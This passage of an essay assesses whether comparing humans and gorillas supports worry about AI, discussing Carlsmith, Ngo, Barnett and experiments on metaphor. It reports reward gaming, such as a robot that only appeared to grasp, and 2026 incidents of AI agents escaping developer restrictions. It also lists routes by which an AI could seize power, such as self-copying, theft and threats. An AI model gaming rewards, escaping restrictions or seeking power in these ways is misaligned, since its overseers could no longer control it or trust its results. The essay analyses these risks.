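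Yudkowsky applied the same test to several of Chollet's arguments. Chollet wrote that a brain with smarter parts has more trouble coordinating them, and Yudkowsky asked why this doesn't prove that humans can't be much smarter than chimps. He answered the claim that a mind always depends on its body, surroundings and culture by saying that this was true of chimps too and "didn't stop humans". Each time, the human case serves as a counterexample. If an argument implies that something can't happen, and it has happened, the argument contains a mistake, even if its conclusion about AI is true. Yudkowsky said he was judging Chollet's arguments, not trying to make the whole case for an intelligence explosion.

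In places he claimed more. He appealed to past cases, calling it "not exactly unprecedented" that big gaps in cognitive ability go with big gaps in power over the environment. To explain how this works, he imagined showing someone in 1517 the design of an air conditioner. They wouldn't recognise it as a way to cool a house, because they wouldn't know how temperature and pressure are related. He thought the gap between humans and chimpanzees was similar but much larger. The example illustrates well how one side can beat another with methods the loser can't foresee. But it doesn't show that better brains bring the advantage, because people in 1517 had the same brains as people today and lacked five centuries of accumulated knowledge.

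One counterexample refutes a claim that something is impossible but not a claim that it is rare, because only the first implies a probability of zero. Suppose someone wonders how often a species with human-level cognition comes to dominate the others, and gives equal weight to four answers: never, 5% of the time, 50% and 95%. They then learn of one such species that did. If that species is a random draw, each answer's new weight is proportional to the probability of dominance under that answer. Those probabilities are 0, 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95, which add up to 1.5, so the 95% answer ends with a weight of 0.95 divided by 1.5, or about 63%.

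| How often such a species comes to dominate | Belief before | After one random case | After one case that was bound to be a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% of the time | 25% | 3% | 33% |
| 50% of the time | 25% | 33% | 33% |
| 95% of the time | 25% | 63% | 33% |

The last column is for a case we would have heard about only if it had succeeded. A newspaper interview with a lottery winner proves that people can win, but it gives no information about the odds, because newspapers don't interview the losers. Humans may be in a similar position, because a species that other animals had wiped out would not be around to discuss its place in nature. The correct values are probably somewhere between the last two columns, since people could have discussed their place in nature tens of thousands of years ago, when they were few and lions were a serious threat. "Never" falls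 to zero in both columns, which is why the possibility proof is much more secure than the argument about probability.

Chollet's essay has circulated under two titles. Yudkowsky replied to it as "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", while the Lifeboat Foundation's repost is titled "The implausibility of intelligence explosion". One species is enough to counter a claim of impossibility, but Yudkowsky would need some idea of the odds to show that an intelligence explosion is plausible.

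### The argument from scarcity

A defender of the comparison can reply that one case is all anybody has. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a forum post about Yudkowsky's use of chimpanzees, says people should want to do better than "a sample size of 1", and looks to other animals for more cases. A commenter answers that the sample is "still n=1" for intelligence above the level at which a species can organise in very large groups. Below that level, the commenter says, differences in intelligence are small enough that other things matter more.

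On this view, we can learn little about superintelligence from the fact that cleverer animals often fail to dominate duller ones, because none of those animals had anything like human cognition. Humans are the only species known to have reached that level, and they came to control the fate of the rest. Dismissing this case because it is the only one would discard most of the direct evidence on what very capable minds do to less capable ones.

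Laplace's rule of succession, which Yudkowsky explains in his reply to Chollet, gives the argument some support. It is a formula for predicting the next result in a series when the underlying frequency is unknown and every value seems equally likely at the start. After *M* successes and *N* failures, the probability that the next trial succeeds is (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2). With no cases, this is 1/2. One success raises it to 2/3, and a second raises it only to 3/4, so the first case changes the forecast more than any later success would. But after one success, on the same assumptions, there is still a one in four chance that the true frequency is below 1/2. The rule also depends on the case being a random draw and the next trial being of the same kind, and critics of the comparison dispute both.

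The human case is valuable because such cases are scarce, but it can't show which human trait mattered, because humans acquired language, large groups, skilful hands and accumulated knowledge as well as bigger brains. Explanations based on any of these traits predict what happened about equally well, so the likelihood ratio between them is close to 1. AI will probably share some of these traits and lack others. The human case also can't show whether there is another threshold above the human one. The commenter who defended the single case concedes this, saying "we just don't know" where the next one is.

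Adding more animals to the comparison rules out the explanation that gorillas depend on human decisions because of some weakness peculiar to gorillas. Tigers and whales depend on human decisions too, though the three differ greatly in strength, diet and habitat. But humans are the dominant species in every case, so twenty dominated species are not twenty independent tests of what intelligence does, just as twenty defeats by one chess champion are not twenty independent tests of that champion's training method.

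The claim that the human case is most of the direct evidence was also stronger in 2017 than it is now. Yudkowsky already had one example from outside biology in AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself and surpassed the whole human tradition of the game in three days. The escapes of 2026 bear more closely on control, since they involved AI agents getting past restrictions that their developers had set. Neither example involves a superintelligence. The escapes also lack the large gap in general ability found in the human case, but because they involve AI systems rather than biological minds, researchers can learn things from them about AI motives and safeguards that they could not learn from apes.

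## The view that the comparison illustrates an argument that stands without it

If researchers can now study AI directly, the case for worrying about it might not need the comparison with apes. Joe Carlsmith gives one of the most detailed versions of that case in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), and he says that the species comparison he uses there isn't the proof. He describes the familiar argument that, just as chimpanzees should have been careful about building humans if they had any choice in the matter, people should be careful about building anything more intelligent than themselves. He calls this "suggestive, but far from airtight", noting that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never ruled them, and that they did nothing to steer human evolution.

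In 2024, in the essay that AI Impacts quotes, Carlsmith still liked the comparison as an intuition pump and said he often uses it when he has only two sentences to explain the risk from AI. When he has more room, he gives a different argument. On the illustration view, this longer argument is just as strong without the comparison. A reader can check this by removing the animals from the argument and seeing what support is left for its conclusion.

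### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith estimates the chance that by 2070 AI causes an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. He is concerned with what he calls APS systems, for "advanced", "planning" and "strategically aware". These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and understand the world well enough to see how gaining power over people would affect those plans.

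| Premise | Carlsmith's probability in 2021, given the premises above it |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems by 2070 | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Building APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that will, but that look attractive to use anyway | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
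| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six figures gives 5.1%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He asked readers not to rely heavily on the numbers, since using low and high values in the same calculation gave results from about 1% to about 40%.

The argument also needs a reason why an AI with the wrong objective would try to gain power rather than just do its job badly. Carlsmith's answer is instrumental convergence, the idea, which Hawking credited to Omohundro, that power helps with almost any objective, including a faulty one. Carlsmith contrasts a power-seeking AI with one that runs an electrical grid and, because its objectives are flawed, sends electricity to only one of two towns during storms. The grid AI could do serious harm, but it isn't trying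 to hack into more computers or stop people from removing it.

### Ngo's four claims

Richard Ngo gave the second species argument its name. Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, uses AGI to mean artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can think about any subject a person can. He admitted that his short version of the argument, in which AIs that don't want to obey leave humanity only the second most powerful "species", relied on vague concepts and intuitions, and he replaced it with four claims:

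1. People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will conflict with what people want.
4. Such AIs will gain control of humanity's future.

Ngo argued that there is a significant chance of all this unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it. He gave no percentages, but he ranked the claims by his confidence in each, assuming the earlier claims in his argument hold. He was most confident that people will build such AIs, then that the AIs would gain control, then that their goals would conflict with ours. He was least confident that they would have large-scale goals.

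Ngo didn't think that greater ability brings control by itself. He observed that a modern person knows far more than anyone in the Stone Age did, but probably couldn't take over the world if sent back there alone. This example usefully corrects the gorilla comparison, which makes it easy to forget that humans met gorillas as a large and growing population. Unlike the time traveller, Ngo's AIs could copy themselves, learn from one another and improve their own designs. Even so, he thought the outcome would depend on how fast AI develops, how transparent it is, how tightly people constrain it and how well people cooperate.

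### Deleting the animals

In his report, Carlsmith discusses both real and imaginary chimpanzees, and he also says a good deal about humans. Removing the chimpanzees would weaken his argument much less than removing what he says about humans.

Removing the animal comparisons hardly changes the premise about incentives. Carlsmith expects people to build APS systems mainly because planning and a broad understanding of the world are useful for selling products, running experiments and winning elections. He also thinks planning might emerge in a system that nobody designed to plan, such as one trained to predict text, if planning helps with the task. Here he warns against reasoning from humans, saying that claims that AI will need the same abilities humans use for a task have a poor track record. His example is StarCraft, a strategy game that seems to demand high-level planning. An AI system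 plays it very well, but it isn't clear whether the system plans in that sense.

The estimate of when people could build such systems doesn't depend on comparisons with animals either. Carlsmith's 65% draws on expert surveys, public forecasts and a model by Ajeya Cotra, which takes the human brain as a reference point and extends trends in machine learning. The model treats the brain as a computer, so its result doesn't depend on humans having become the dominant species. Carlsmith also compares the hardware directly. Neurons fire at most hundreds of times a second, while a computer chip can run through about two billion cycles in the same time. He does cite the differences in ability between species as a sign that minds better than ours are possible, but his argument would be almost as strong without this evidence.

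The argument that it is hard to align an AI, or get it to pursue what its designers intend, rests largely on experiments with software. Carlsmith describes an AI that was supposed to complete a boat race. Its designers rewarded it for hitting green blocks along the course, and it learned to drive in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly. Other researchers used human ratings to train a robot to grasp things, and it learned to position its hand so that it only appeared to the raters to be grasping them. In both cases the reward stood in for what the designers wanted, and the AI found a way to get the reward without doing the task.

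Humans do appear in the next part of his case, about AIs that earn the right reward but acquire the wrong motive. Evolution selected for creatures that pass on their genes, but it produced people who care about sex and status and who use birth control. Carlsmith offers this as an example that some people give, alongside two others. In one, simulated creatures that hid from predators in trees became so attached to the trees that they starved rather than leave. In the other, which is hypothetical, an AI trained to reach the exit of a maze learns to look for green arrows instead, because a green arrow marked the exit in every training maze. Deleting the humans would weaken the case, because they are the only example that involves a highly intelligent agent. But this example likens AI companies to evolution, unlike the gorilla comparison, and it would work just as well if humans had never harmed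 or controlled another animal.

Carlsmith also wrote in 2021 that attempts by early AI agents to break out of contained environments or get unauthorised access to resources would be important evidence about how well alignment techniques work. The escapes that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 closely fit that description. They support the alignment premise in a way that comparisons with evolution or apes cannot.

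Steven Pinker and others have objected to the argument from instrumental convergence that AI lacks the evolutionary history that made humans want power, much as the biologist in Hawking's question-and-answer session did. Carlsmith replies that some versions of this objection miss the point, because the argument rests on the usefulness of power for achieving objectives rather than on the human example. OpenAI saw a simple form of this usefulness when it trained two teams of AI players at hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for spotting them, but rewarded neither side for touching the objects. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with the blocks, the seekers learned to get in with a ramp, and then the hiders learned to lock the ramp away first.

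The experiment shows that AIs can learn to take control of resources without direct reward for it. It is much weaker evidence that companies will fail to prevent this when they try, because nobody in the experiment was trying to discourage it, as Carlsmith notes. He takes more seriously a version of the objection in which training could select strongly *against* seeking power, which evolution never did. Removing the example of humans from the argument doesn't make that possibility less likely.

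Carlsmith uses imaginary chimpanzees to explain why anybody would use a dangerous system. Scientists have engineered them to be cleverer than people. They work for food and entertainment, and they can design vaccines, clean energy technology and military strategies, but they would seize power in some circumstances if it got them more food. He thinks people would find it very hard not to use them, especially during a pandemic or when a rival was already using them. Because he made the story up, it can't be evidence of what people would do. The support for his argument comes from facts about people and markets, which he also presents without the chimpanzees: some developers will be less cautious than others, competition will push the rest to follow, and a system can pass every test in order to be released. He compares this with climate change, which is still getting worse even though scientists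 first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896.

The last premise, that losing power would be a catastrophe, also doesn't depend on what humans did to other species. Carlsmith doubts that very intelligent minds would all come to want good things. If programmers build an AI to lose at chess, he says, making it more intelligent won't lead it to see that it ought to win, or to start reducing poverty. This argument about how goals relate to intelligence links losing control to losing what is valuable, which the gorilla comparison doesn't do.

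### The premise that leans on the human record

Carlsmith mentions real chimpanzees again when he discusses the premise that AI takes power from nearly all of humanity. Chimpanzees have very little power even though no single person or institution rules the world, so humans could lose power to many competing AIs without any one of them dominating the others. The example shows that this is possible, and he could make the same point with a small country surrounded by large rivals.

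But the premise also needs some reason to think that cognitive ability matters so much in a contest for power. Carlsmith gives one in what he calls the backdrop to the argument, before he introduces any of the six premises. The backdrop begins with the claim that "intelligent agency is an extremely powerful force for controlling and transforming the world". In support, he observes that humans control their surroundings on a scale no other species has approached, citing Tokyo, the Large Hadron Collider and an enormous open-pit mine in Utah. He thinks something about human minds is central to explaining this. So even without the chimpanzees and the gorillas, Carlsmith still relies on the fact that one species with unusual minds transformed the planet, and that fact is most of what makes the gorilla comparison persuasive.

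His definition of APS systems partly substitutes for the comparison. They are better than the best humans at tasks that bring power today, so he doesn't have to infer from intelligence in general that they would be powerful. Much of the evidence that hacking, military strategy or scientific research brings power comes from rivalry between people, not between people and gorillas. He also lists ways an AI might gain power, such as stealing money, copying itself onto other computers, paying or threatening people, and taking over automated factories. But he notes that advanced research needs laboratories and time, factories are hard to hide, and people will have AI systems of their own to help them resist.

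This substitute makes the argument more specific but supports only part of its conclusion. A gifted hacker can become rich and dangerous, but no hacker has ever taken power from everybody else. The only example on that scale is what humans as a whole did to the other animals. Carlsmith acknowledges this weakness in a note to the backdrop, where he writes that the case for caution might mislead people about how much of humanity's rise was due to intelligence and how much to technology, culture and trade, and about whether it is individuals or groups that matter.

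Because the six probabilities are multiplied together, if one of them depends on the human record, setting that record aside lowers the overall estimate by the same proportion. Suppose a reader accepts all of Carlsmith's 2021 figures but thinks that half of the 40% for humanity losing power comes from the human record. Without it, the 40% becomes 20%, and the overall estimate falls from 5.1% to 2.6%. If three quarters came from the human record, the estimate would fall to 1.3%. These shares are invented, and Carlsmith doesn't divide up his 40% this way, perhaps because it is too hard to set aside something that everybody already knows.

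The 40% is also conditional on the earlier premises, including the one about a trillion dollars of damage. Anyone who had lived through that damage would know a great deal about what AI can do and would need the human record less. But the record then matters more for judging whether AI could do so much damage at all, so some of the dependence on it has shifted to an earlier premise.

Ngo's argument loses more without the comparison. His reasons for expecting conflicting goals don't depend on it, because they are about complicated human desires and the crude tools people have for shaping an AI's goals. His reasons for expecting large-scale goals are also about training, namely that many training environments reward the pursuit of goals and that a goal learned on small tasks may carry over to larger ones. But in the conclusion to *AGI safety from first principles*, he concedes that his arguments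 about goals may have relied too much on treating AI as if it were human. He adds that it is very unclear how else to reason about generally intelligent systems.

Ngo writes that the main reason to expect AGI to be a major event is that human history shows how important intelligence is. He adds that human success also took a "relentless drive to survive and thrive", without which people "wouldn't have gotten anywhere". If he is right about the drive, the human record supports his claim about control only for AIs that have large-scale goals, and he is least sure that AIs will have such goals. Deleting humans from his report would remove the example he reasons from most often. He compares the development of AI with the evolution of human intelligence throughout, and defends this by saying that humans are the best example available, even though the two processes aren't fully alike.

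### What the authors wrote before and after criticism

A critic might suspect that people call the comparison an illustration only after it has failed as an argument. A speaker could alarm an audience with gorillas, then say they were only an illustration when someone asks about mice. If so, we would expect authors to have made a strong claim before they were criticised and a weaker one afterwards.

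Carlsmith's writing doesn't follow that pattern. The objections about mice and who steered human evolution come directly after the chimpanzee argument in the 2021 report, and in 2024 his verdict went only from "far from airtight" to "very far". He had talked to critics while writing, and he thanks Katja Grace and the researcher Ben Garfinkel for discussing the note on intelligence and culture. Their comments may have prompted some of his caution, but it was already there when the report came out. Garfinkel and others had also suggested in 2019 that the arguments for AI risk had drifted over time. Carlsmith saw some of this in places, but said his own central thought had stayed much the same: advanced artificial agents would be very powerful, and if their objectives were wrong, they might have reasons to take power from people.

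The 2024 essay shows even more clearly that the animals are illustrations. Carlsmith regrets that the second species argument presents a new kind of mind mainly as a threat, and he uses other animals to show what it omits. In the documentary *My Octopus Teacher*, a filmmaker dives every day to visit a wild octopus until she reaches out and touches his hand, which Carlsmith takes as a model of gentleness towards something very unlike us. In *Grizzly Man*, Timothy Treadwell approaches bears with the same openness for thirteen summers, until one of them kills and eats him and his girlfriend. Carlsmith uses the octopus to show one attitude and the bear to show its danger, without asking which animal better predicts what AI will do. He says AIs will be unlike either, because people will train them to seem human. Anyone who treated the animals as evidence about AI would have to explain why the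 octopus and the bear support opposite conclusions.

Carlsmith's two-sentence version is harder to defend. It has one premise, that AGIs would be like a second and more powerful species on Earth, and the conclusion "That's scary." Someone who hears only this version learns neither the six premises nor that he put the risk at 5% or 10%. For that listener the comparison is the argument, whatever Carlsmith intends. So the illustration view is right about the chimpanzees in his report, which he could cut without changing any of its probabilities. It is only partly right about the human record, which his backdrop depends on, and wrong about the short version when people hear nothing else.

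Ngo's position hasn't weakened either, but he never claimed that humans were only an illustration. In a 2020 report he called the second species argument plausible and said people should take it very seriously. He also borrowed a different comparison, from Stuart Russell, to separate that advice from how likely the argument is to be correct. If a message from space announced that aliens would land within a century, people should prepare even if they doubted the message and didn't know whether the aliens were hostile. Ngo warned against taking this reasoning too far, for example by claiming that AI safety should be a priority even if the chance of catastrophe were much less than 1%.

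By 2023, critics were asking for a formal model of the risk. Ngo (2023), by then at OpenAI, replied in *From the comments, on AI safety*, published on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. He agreed that researchers hadn't tried hard enough to set out their arguments in formal papers, but doubted that a formal model would shed much light. He said that a later paper of his was meant to establish AI that seeks power against its designers' wishes as "a credible scientific hypothesis". This is about as strong as his 2020 claim, and close to the verdict a good analogy can receive on Bartha's test.

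Bostrom, by contrast, put more weight on the gorillas when Scott Simon questioned him in a radio interview. Ngo is closer to Bostrom than to Carlsmith on this point. He states premises about training and goals that Bostrom's sentence about gorillas lacks, and he doubts that ability alone brings control, but he still treats the rise of humans as the main evidence that intelligence on this scale would matter.

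## The view that the comparison misleads and should be dropped

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the future of AI, thinks that comparisons like the one in Carlsmith's two-sentence version do more harm than good. In *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies* (2024), he argued that people should largely stop using analogies when they discuss the dangers of AI. He accepts that an analogy can help to explain an idea, but he objects that audiences consistently mistake analogies for arguments and that speakers often intend them as arguments.

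### Barnett: a picture that looks like a model

Barnett collected ten comparisons for AI, only some of which involve animals. Rob Wiblin compared predicting AI to predicting the octopus by studying only its ancestor, the sea snail. Carlsmith suggested an engineered virus, which gets harder to contain once it escapes. Cotra suggested a corporation, whose goals often aren't a simple average of what its people want. Barnett says such comparisons establish "almost nothing of importance" about how real AIs work, but leave the audience feeling that they have a model of AI. The list gives him some support, because an octopus makes plans and a virus doesn't, so anyone who found all ten comparisons convincing would have no consistent idea of what AI is like.

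He thinks this happens whatever the speaker intends. Cotra compared AI to a hand-reared chimpanzee to show that good behaviour during training might not last. But the comparison also made her listeners think of a wild animal with violent impulses that comes from outside human society, and she had given no reason to think that AI resembles a chimpanzee in those ways. Barnett adds that people who worry about AI readily criticise comparisons with toasters or Google Maps, and he wants them to be as strict with their own. He suspects they choose animals for the image they evoke, and asks why Cotra didn't choose a golden retriever.

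In a footnote, Barnett distinguishes three purposes that an analogy can serve: explaining a new concept, evoking a picture, or giving an example from a reference class to help establish a base rate. He considers analogies of the first two kinds generally bad as arguments, even when they are good explanations. He considers those of the third kind weak arguments until somebody makes them rigorous by deliberately searching for all the relevant examples in the class, without favouring the ones that evoke a preferred image, and then working out the base rate.

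Bostrom's single sentence about gorillas falls far short of this standard. Hinton comes closer, because he asks people to look around for cases and names the exceptions, but he never lists the cases he counted. Barnett agrees that the chimpanzee comparison works well if Cotra only wanted to show that a misaligned AI is logically possible, though his footnote leaves out this more modest use.

The footnote is too strict in one respect, because an analogy can be good evidence without a base rate. Franklin had no base rate for lightning, and an analogy can pass Bartha's test without one. An analogy that passes already supplies much of the "object-level" argument, one about AI systems themselves, that Barnett wants people to use instead.

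### Brock: which capacities, and power over whom?

Mike Brock, who writes the newsletter *Notes from the Circus*, reached a similar view after listening to many political podcasts. In *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, Brock (2026) complains that guests ask listeners to imagine being the animal before anyone has defined intelligence. He wants hosts to ask which of the animal's properties the guest is attributing to the software, and how anyone established that the software has them. If the guest answers that the software will be much smarter, the answer still relies on an undefined notion of intelligence.

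Brock traces the comparison to Bostrom's 2015 radio interview. He writes that the gorilla supplies "a picture of helplessness", but that the comparison doesn't show which capacities would put humans in that position or how a machine's accomplishments would become power over people who may oppose it. He thinks "smarter" hides several separate claims. The argument moves from a system that is better at some task to one that is generally smarter, then to one that can pursue a future of its own choosing, and then to human extinction, and any of these steps could fail.

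He also points out that serious definitions of intelligence differ. Chollet defines it as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, because training and prior knowledge can make a system look more general than it is. In an academic paper, Bostrom used the word to mean roughly skill at finding means to an end. OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work".

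Humans beat gorillas on all three measures, so we can't tell from the gorilla's fate which of them brings power. An AI system could do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, it might do most paid work well because its developers trained it on that work, yet learn unfamiliar things slowly. We would still need to know whether such a system could take control from people who were trying to stop it, and the comparison with gorillas doesn't help to answer that.

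Carlsmith largely meets Brock's demand in his longer argument, where he names the capacities and lists ways to turn them into power. Brock's objection therefore applies much more to the podcast version and to Bostrom's remark than to the six premises.

A defender of the gorilla comparison could also say that Brock asks for too much, since gorillas couldn't have listed the capacities that would defeat them either. Yudkowsky makes the same point with his air conditioner example. But people fail to understand many things that never harm them, so being unable to give a detailed account of such capacities is not a reason to expect defeat.

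Brock spends part of the essay on whether software experiences anything, and warns that a system's resistance to interruption wouldn't prove that it fears death. That is true, but the argument about control doesn't depend on the system feeling fear. He concedes this when he says that agents connected to consequential systems can do destructive work, and that their failures "need not remain on a screen".

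### Is Barnett's own picture an analogy?

After criticising other people's pictures of AI, Barnett offered his own. He expects AIs to be "born directly into our society" and shaped to fill "largely human-shaped holes" in it. He also expects them to speak human languages, share many human concepts and provide friendship to hundreds of millions of people. He described this as a straightforward extrapolation of 2024 trends.

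One reader objected that Barnett was comparing AIs to children without admitting it. Children are born into a society too, and people expect children who get plenty of company and attention to turn out well. The reader said the same facts would sound alarming if the passage had begun with inscrutable alien minds that had learned from the internet how to manipulate people, and that were then everywhere, talking to everyone and offering friendship. The reader thought a hidden analogy was worse than an open one, because with an open one people can at least see which assumptions to attack.

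Barnett replied that he had been deliberately evocative and had set the passage apart from his argument. He then added a paragraph to the post saying outright that the passage was not an argument. This answers the charge of inconsistency. The exchange is also a small piece of evidence for his main thesis, since at least one reader treated a picture as an argument although its author hadn't meant it as one. (The reader may have been looking for a contradiction, of course.)

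Other readers drew quite different comparisons from the same description. One said it made AIs sound like immigrants, who would take people's jobs and change the character of society. Another agreed with almost every sentence but still expected AIs to be alien, rejecting only Barnett's claim that human engineering will directly determine how AIs behave. This reader and Barnett disagree about what developers can do, and comparing AIs to animals, children or aliens will not settle that. The escapes that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 count against the strongest form of Barnett's claim. Barnett had returned to the subject in 2025, in a critique he wrote with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu.

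David Manheim, commenting under Barnett's post, objected to the word "straightforward". The AIs in dispute don't exist yet, so nobody can check claims about them directly, and Barnett hadn't given a detailed model or any concrete predictions. Manheim called this kind of extrapolation "reasoning by analogy with extra steps". He said an analogy at least makes the argument clear, whereas an appeal to trends can obscure the reasoning.

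He is right that extrapolating from today's systems means comparing future AI to present AI, and that this comparison can fail, since future developers might train AI in an entirely different way. But some comparisons are closer than others. A language model and its successor may share a training method, a developer and much of their data, and a forecast based on them can turn out wrong within a year or two, while predictions based on gorillas rarely come with a date. One reader thought the familiarity of today's models is a danger, because people will assume that the patterns they have seen will continue, whereas from a comparison with aliens they mostly learn that they don't know what to expect. Barnett answered that "alien" makes people think of something more specific, often a Hollywood species bent on extermination.

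### Judge the point, not the animal

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thought Barnett was criticising the wrong thing. Future AI will resemble aliens, domesticated animals and today's language models in some ways and differ from them in others, he said, so it makes no sense to ask which of them it resembles overall. He thought people should ask whether the speaker is using the analogy to make a specific point, and whether that point is correct. Byrnes had opened a physics textbook at random and found electromagnetic fields compared to shaking strings, and nobody objects to that comparison because fields and strings are very different. He also complained that Barnett had stripped his ten examples of their context, which made it impossible to tell whether the speakers had used the analogies well.

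Barnett broadly agreed but said that people apply this test unevenly. In his experience, readers who worry about AI object much more when he compares AIs to domesticated animals than when others compare them to aliens, which nobody has ever observed. Byrnes accepted that some readers reward anything gloomy and vote down the rest.

Byrnes's test is a good one, and it agrees with Norton's view that an analogy can hold for one conclusion and fail for another, but passing it isn't enough. The comparison with strings works because the same wave equation describes both, so a physicist can use it to make a prediction and then check it by measurement. Bostrom's remark on the radio also made a specific point, but it gave no reason to think that what held for humans and gorillas would hold for machines and humans. Byrnes's test therefore rules out comparisons that only create a mood, but does little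 to strengthen or weaken the gorilla comparison.

### Can anyone do without analogies?

Several readers thought Barnett was asking for the impossible. One said that giving up analogies in a new field would be like giving up thinking, and that discarding evolution would be a mistake because it is a major source of evidence about how intelligence arises. Another cited Douglas Hofstadter, who holds that people can't think without analogy. A third observed that the vocabulary of AI is full of analogies, such as "neural networks", which have little in common with brains, and "attention", which in a language model is not what psychologists mean by the word.

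These replies defend analogy in general, as Hesse did, rather than any particular analogy. Engineers can safely use the word "attention" because it has a precise mathematical definition, and nobody concludes from the word that a model gets bored. One of Barnett's supporters defended their own analogies in the same way. When Byrnes pointed out that their writing was full of them, the supporter answered that every one could be replaced by an explanation in abstract terms, such as pseudocode.

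Barnett, who had used analogies himself, wanted people to stop resting their conclusions on them, but he wasn't asking for a ban. Another reader warned that even this has a drawback. Once a community frowns on a form of argument, people also avoid it where it would have helped, because they dislike having to justify doing what others don't do.

Chris Leong raised a more practical objection in a comment on Barnett's post. He wrote that most people need something concrete to hold on to, so it would be a losing strategy for one side to give up its analogies. He proposed that writers offer two analogies at a time, their preferred one and a plausible rival, and explain why AI is closer to the first or where it lies between them. For example, a writer could pair the gorilla with the household cat, whose owners are also far more intelligent than it is. The writer would then have to explain why one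 outcome is likelier than the other, which is much easier in an essay than on a podcast.

Another participant suggested that people may use analogies freely but should treat them as weaker evidence than reference classes or explicit models. The participant thought it fair to answer an analogy with a rival one, as long as both sides soon move on to how each resembles AI. They saw no sharp line between an analogy and a reference class. In their view, a reference class is good to the extent that people don't dispute it, and if each side keeps proposing a different class, the two sides are trading analogies.

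The ranking works well for forecasts, but it needs an exception for counterexamples like the one Yudkowsky used against Chollet. It also assumes that someone has built a trustworthy model. Carlsmith's six premises are among the better candidates, but they rest partly on the human record, so the evidence ranked highest depends in part on the evidence ranked lowest.

### Do pictures persuade people who don't notice them?

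Barnett offered no experiments for his psychological claim that analogies plant false pictures whatever the speaker intends. Psychologists have studied a similar question using metaphors for crime. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in the fictional city of Addison. Half read that crime was a "wild beast preying on" the city and half that it was a "virus infecting" it, with the same statistics in both versions. When asked what Addison should do, 74% of those who read about a beast suggested enforcement, such as more police or longer sentences, compared with 56% of those who read about a virus. The others mostly suggested social reforms, such as better schools.

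In a second experiment the two reports differed by only one word, "beast" or "virus", and the gap was almost as large. In a third, which tested whether the word alone was responsible, participants gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report without any metaphor. The gap disappeared. In the last two experiments, participants chose which of four issues to investigate, two of them about enforcement (the police and the prisons). The metaphor affected their choice when it came at the start of the report but not at the end. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor works by shaping how people take in the information that follows.

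If that is right, the gorilla comparison will influence how an audience hears a talk more if it comes at the start than at the end. A cautious speaker could therefore give the argument first.

The researchers called the effect covert because only 3% of the students in the first experiment marked the metaphor when asked which part of the report had influenced them most. But this question understates awareness of the metaphor, because a student who knew that the beast had influenced them a little would still have underlined the murder figures if those had influenced them more. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013), in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, found the effect again when people chose from a list of solutions, and again very few thought the metaphor had played an important part in their decision.

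Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, then ran four experiments using the later study's list and found no effect. They added a neutral version, "Crime is a problem", which the original studies lacked. They also wrote versions without phrases such as "defense systems have weakened", which might have kept the beast or the virus in the reader's mind. The first experiment was in Dutch and the others were in English. The first three had about 250 participants each and could easily have missed a small effect, so they designed the fourth to detect one, which required at least 967 participants. It had 1,026.

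| Experiment | Answers counted | Chose enforcement after "beast" | After "virus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky 2011: several metaphorical phrases | 455 | 74% | 56% |
| One word, at the start | 246 | 71% | 54% |
| Synonym task, no metaphor in the report | 220 | 64% | 65% |
| One word at the start, choice of what to investigate | 178 | 40% | 22% |
| One word at the end, choice of what to investigate | 172 | 31% | 36% |
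| Steen and colleagues' largest experiment: first choice from a list | 1,026 | 53% | 55% |

In this largest experiment, 56% of the people who read the neutral version put an enforcement measure first, slightly more than in either of the other groups. Reading about crime did change people's minds, however. In their first two experiments, Steen and colleagues asked for opinions before and after the report and counted how many of each person's top two measures involved enforcement. The average rose from 1.16 to 1.44 in the Netherlands and from 0.75 to 1.15 in the United States, whichever opening people had read. Similarly, people who leave a talk that compares us to gorillas more worried about AI may have been worried by the subject itself, and may have reacted the same way without the comparison.

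The dispute continued with Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), who reported in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* that general opinion about crime had shifted, but that metaphors still influenced how people reasoned about it. They stressed that such experiments need up-to-date measures of opinion and carefully controlled texts. That may explain part of the disagreement. It also means that a change in public mood or in the wording of a list could hide the effect.

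These experiments only partly support Barnett's claim. They suggest that a metaphor can sometimes influence people who don't think it mattered, but not that it reliably does. They don't test the part about intent, because none of the reports warned readers not to take the beast literally. They also concern crime, on which most people already have opinions. Far fewer people have settled views on superintelligence, which could make them easier to sway. But the gorilla comparison is much more conspicuous than a single word in a report, so people are more likely to notice it and argue back. A direct test would present the same case for AI risk in four versions (with gorillas, with a gentler animal, with no animal, and with gorillas plus a disclaimer) and ask people to estimate the risk before and after.

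The crime studies measured which remedy people preferred, and comparisons for AI suggest remedies too. Hinton's tiger cub suggests confining AI or not building it, while the mother and baby suggest giving AI the right instincts. *AI is Like…*, the Institute for Law & AI's review of 55 analogies for AI, describes cases in which the choice of analogy materially influenced internet policy and, more recently, AI law. Such cases are harder to interpret than an experiment, because lawyers and politicians often pick the analogy that suits the policy they already want. The review recommends that policymakers use analogies more reflectively, not that they stop using them.

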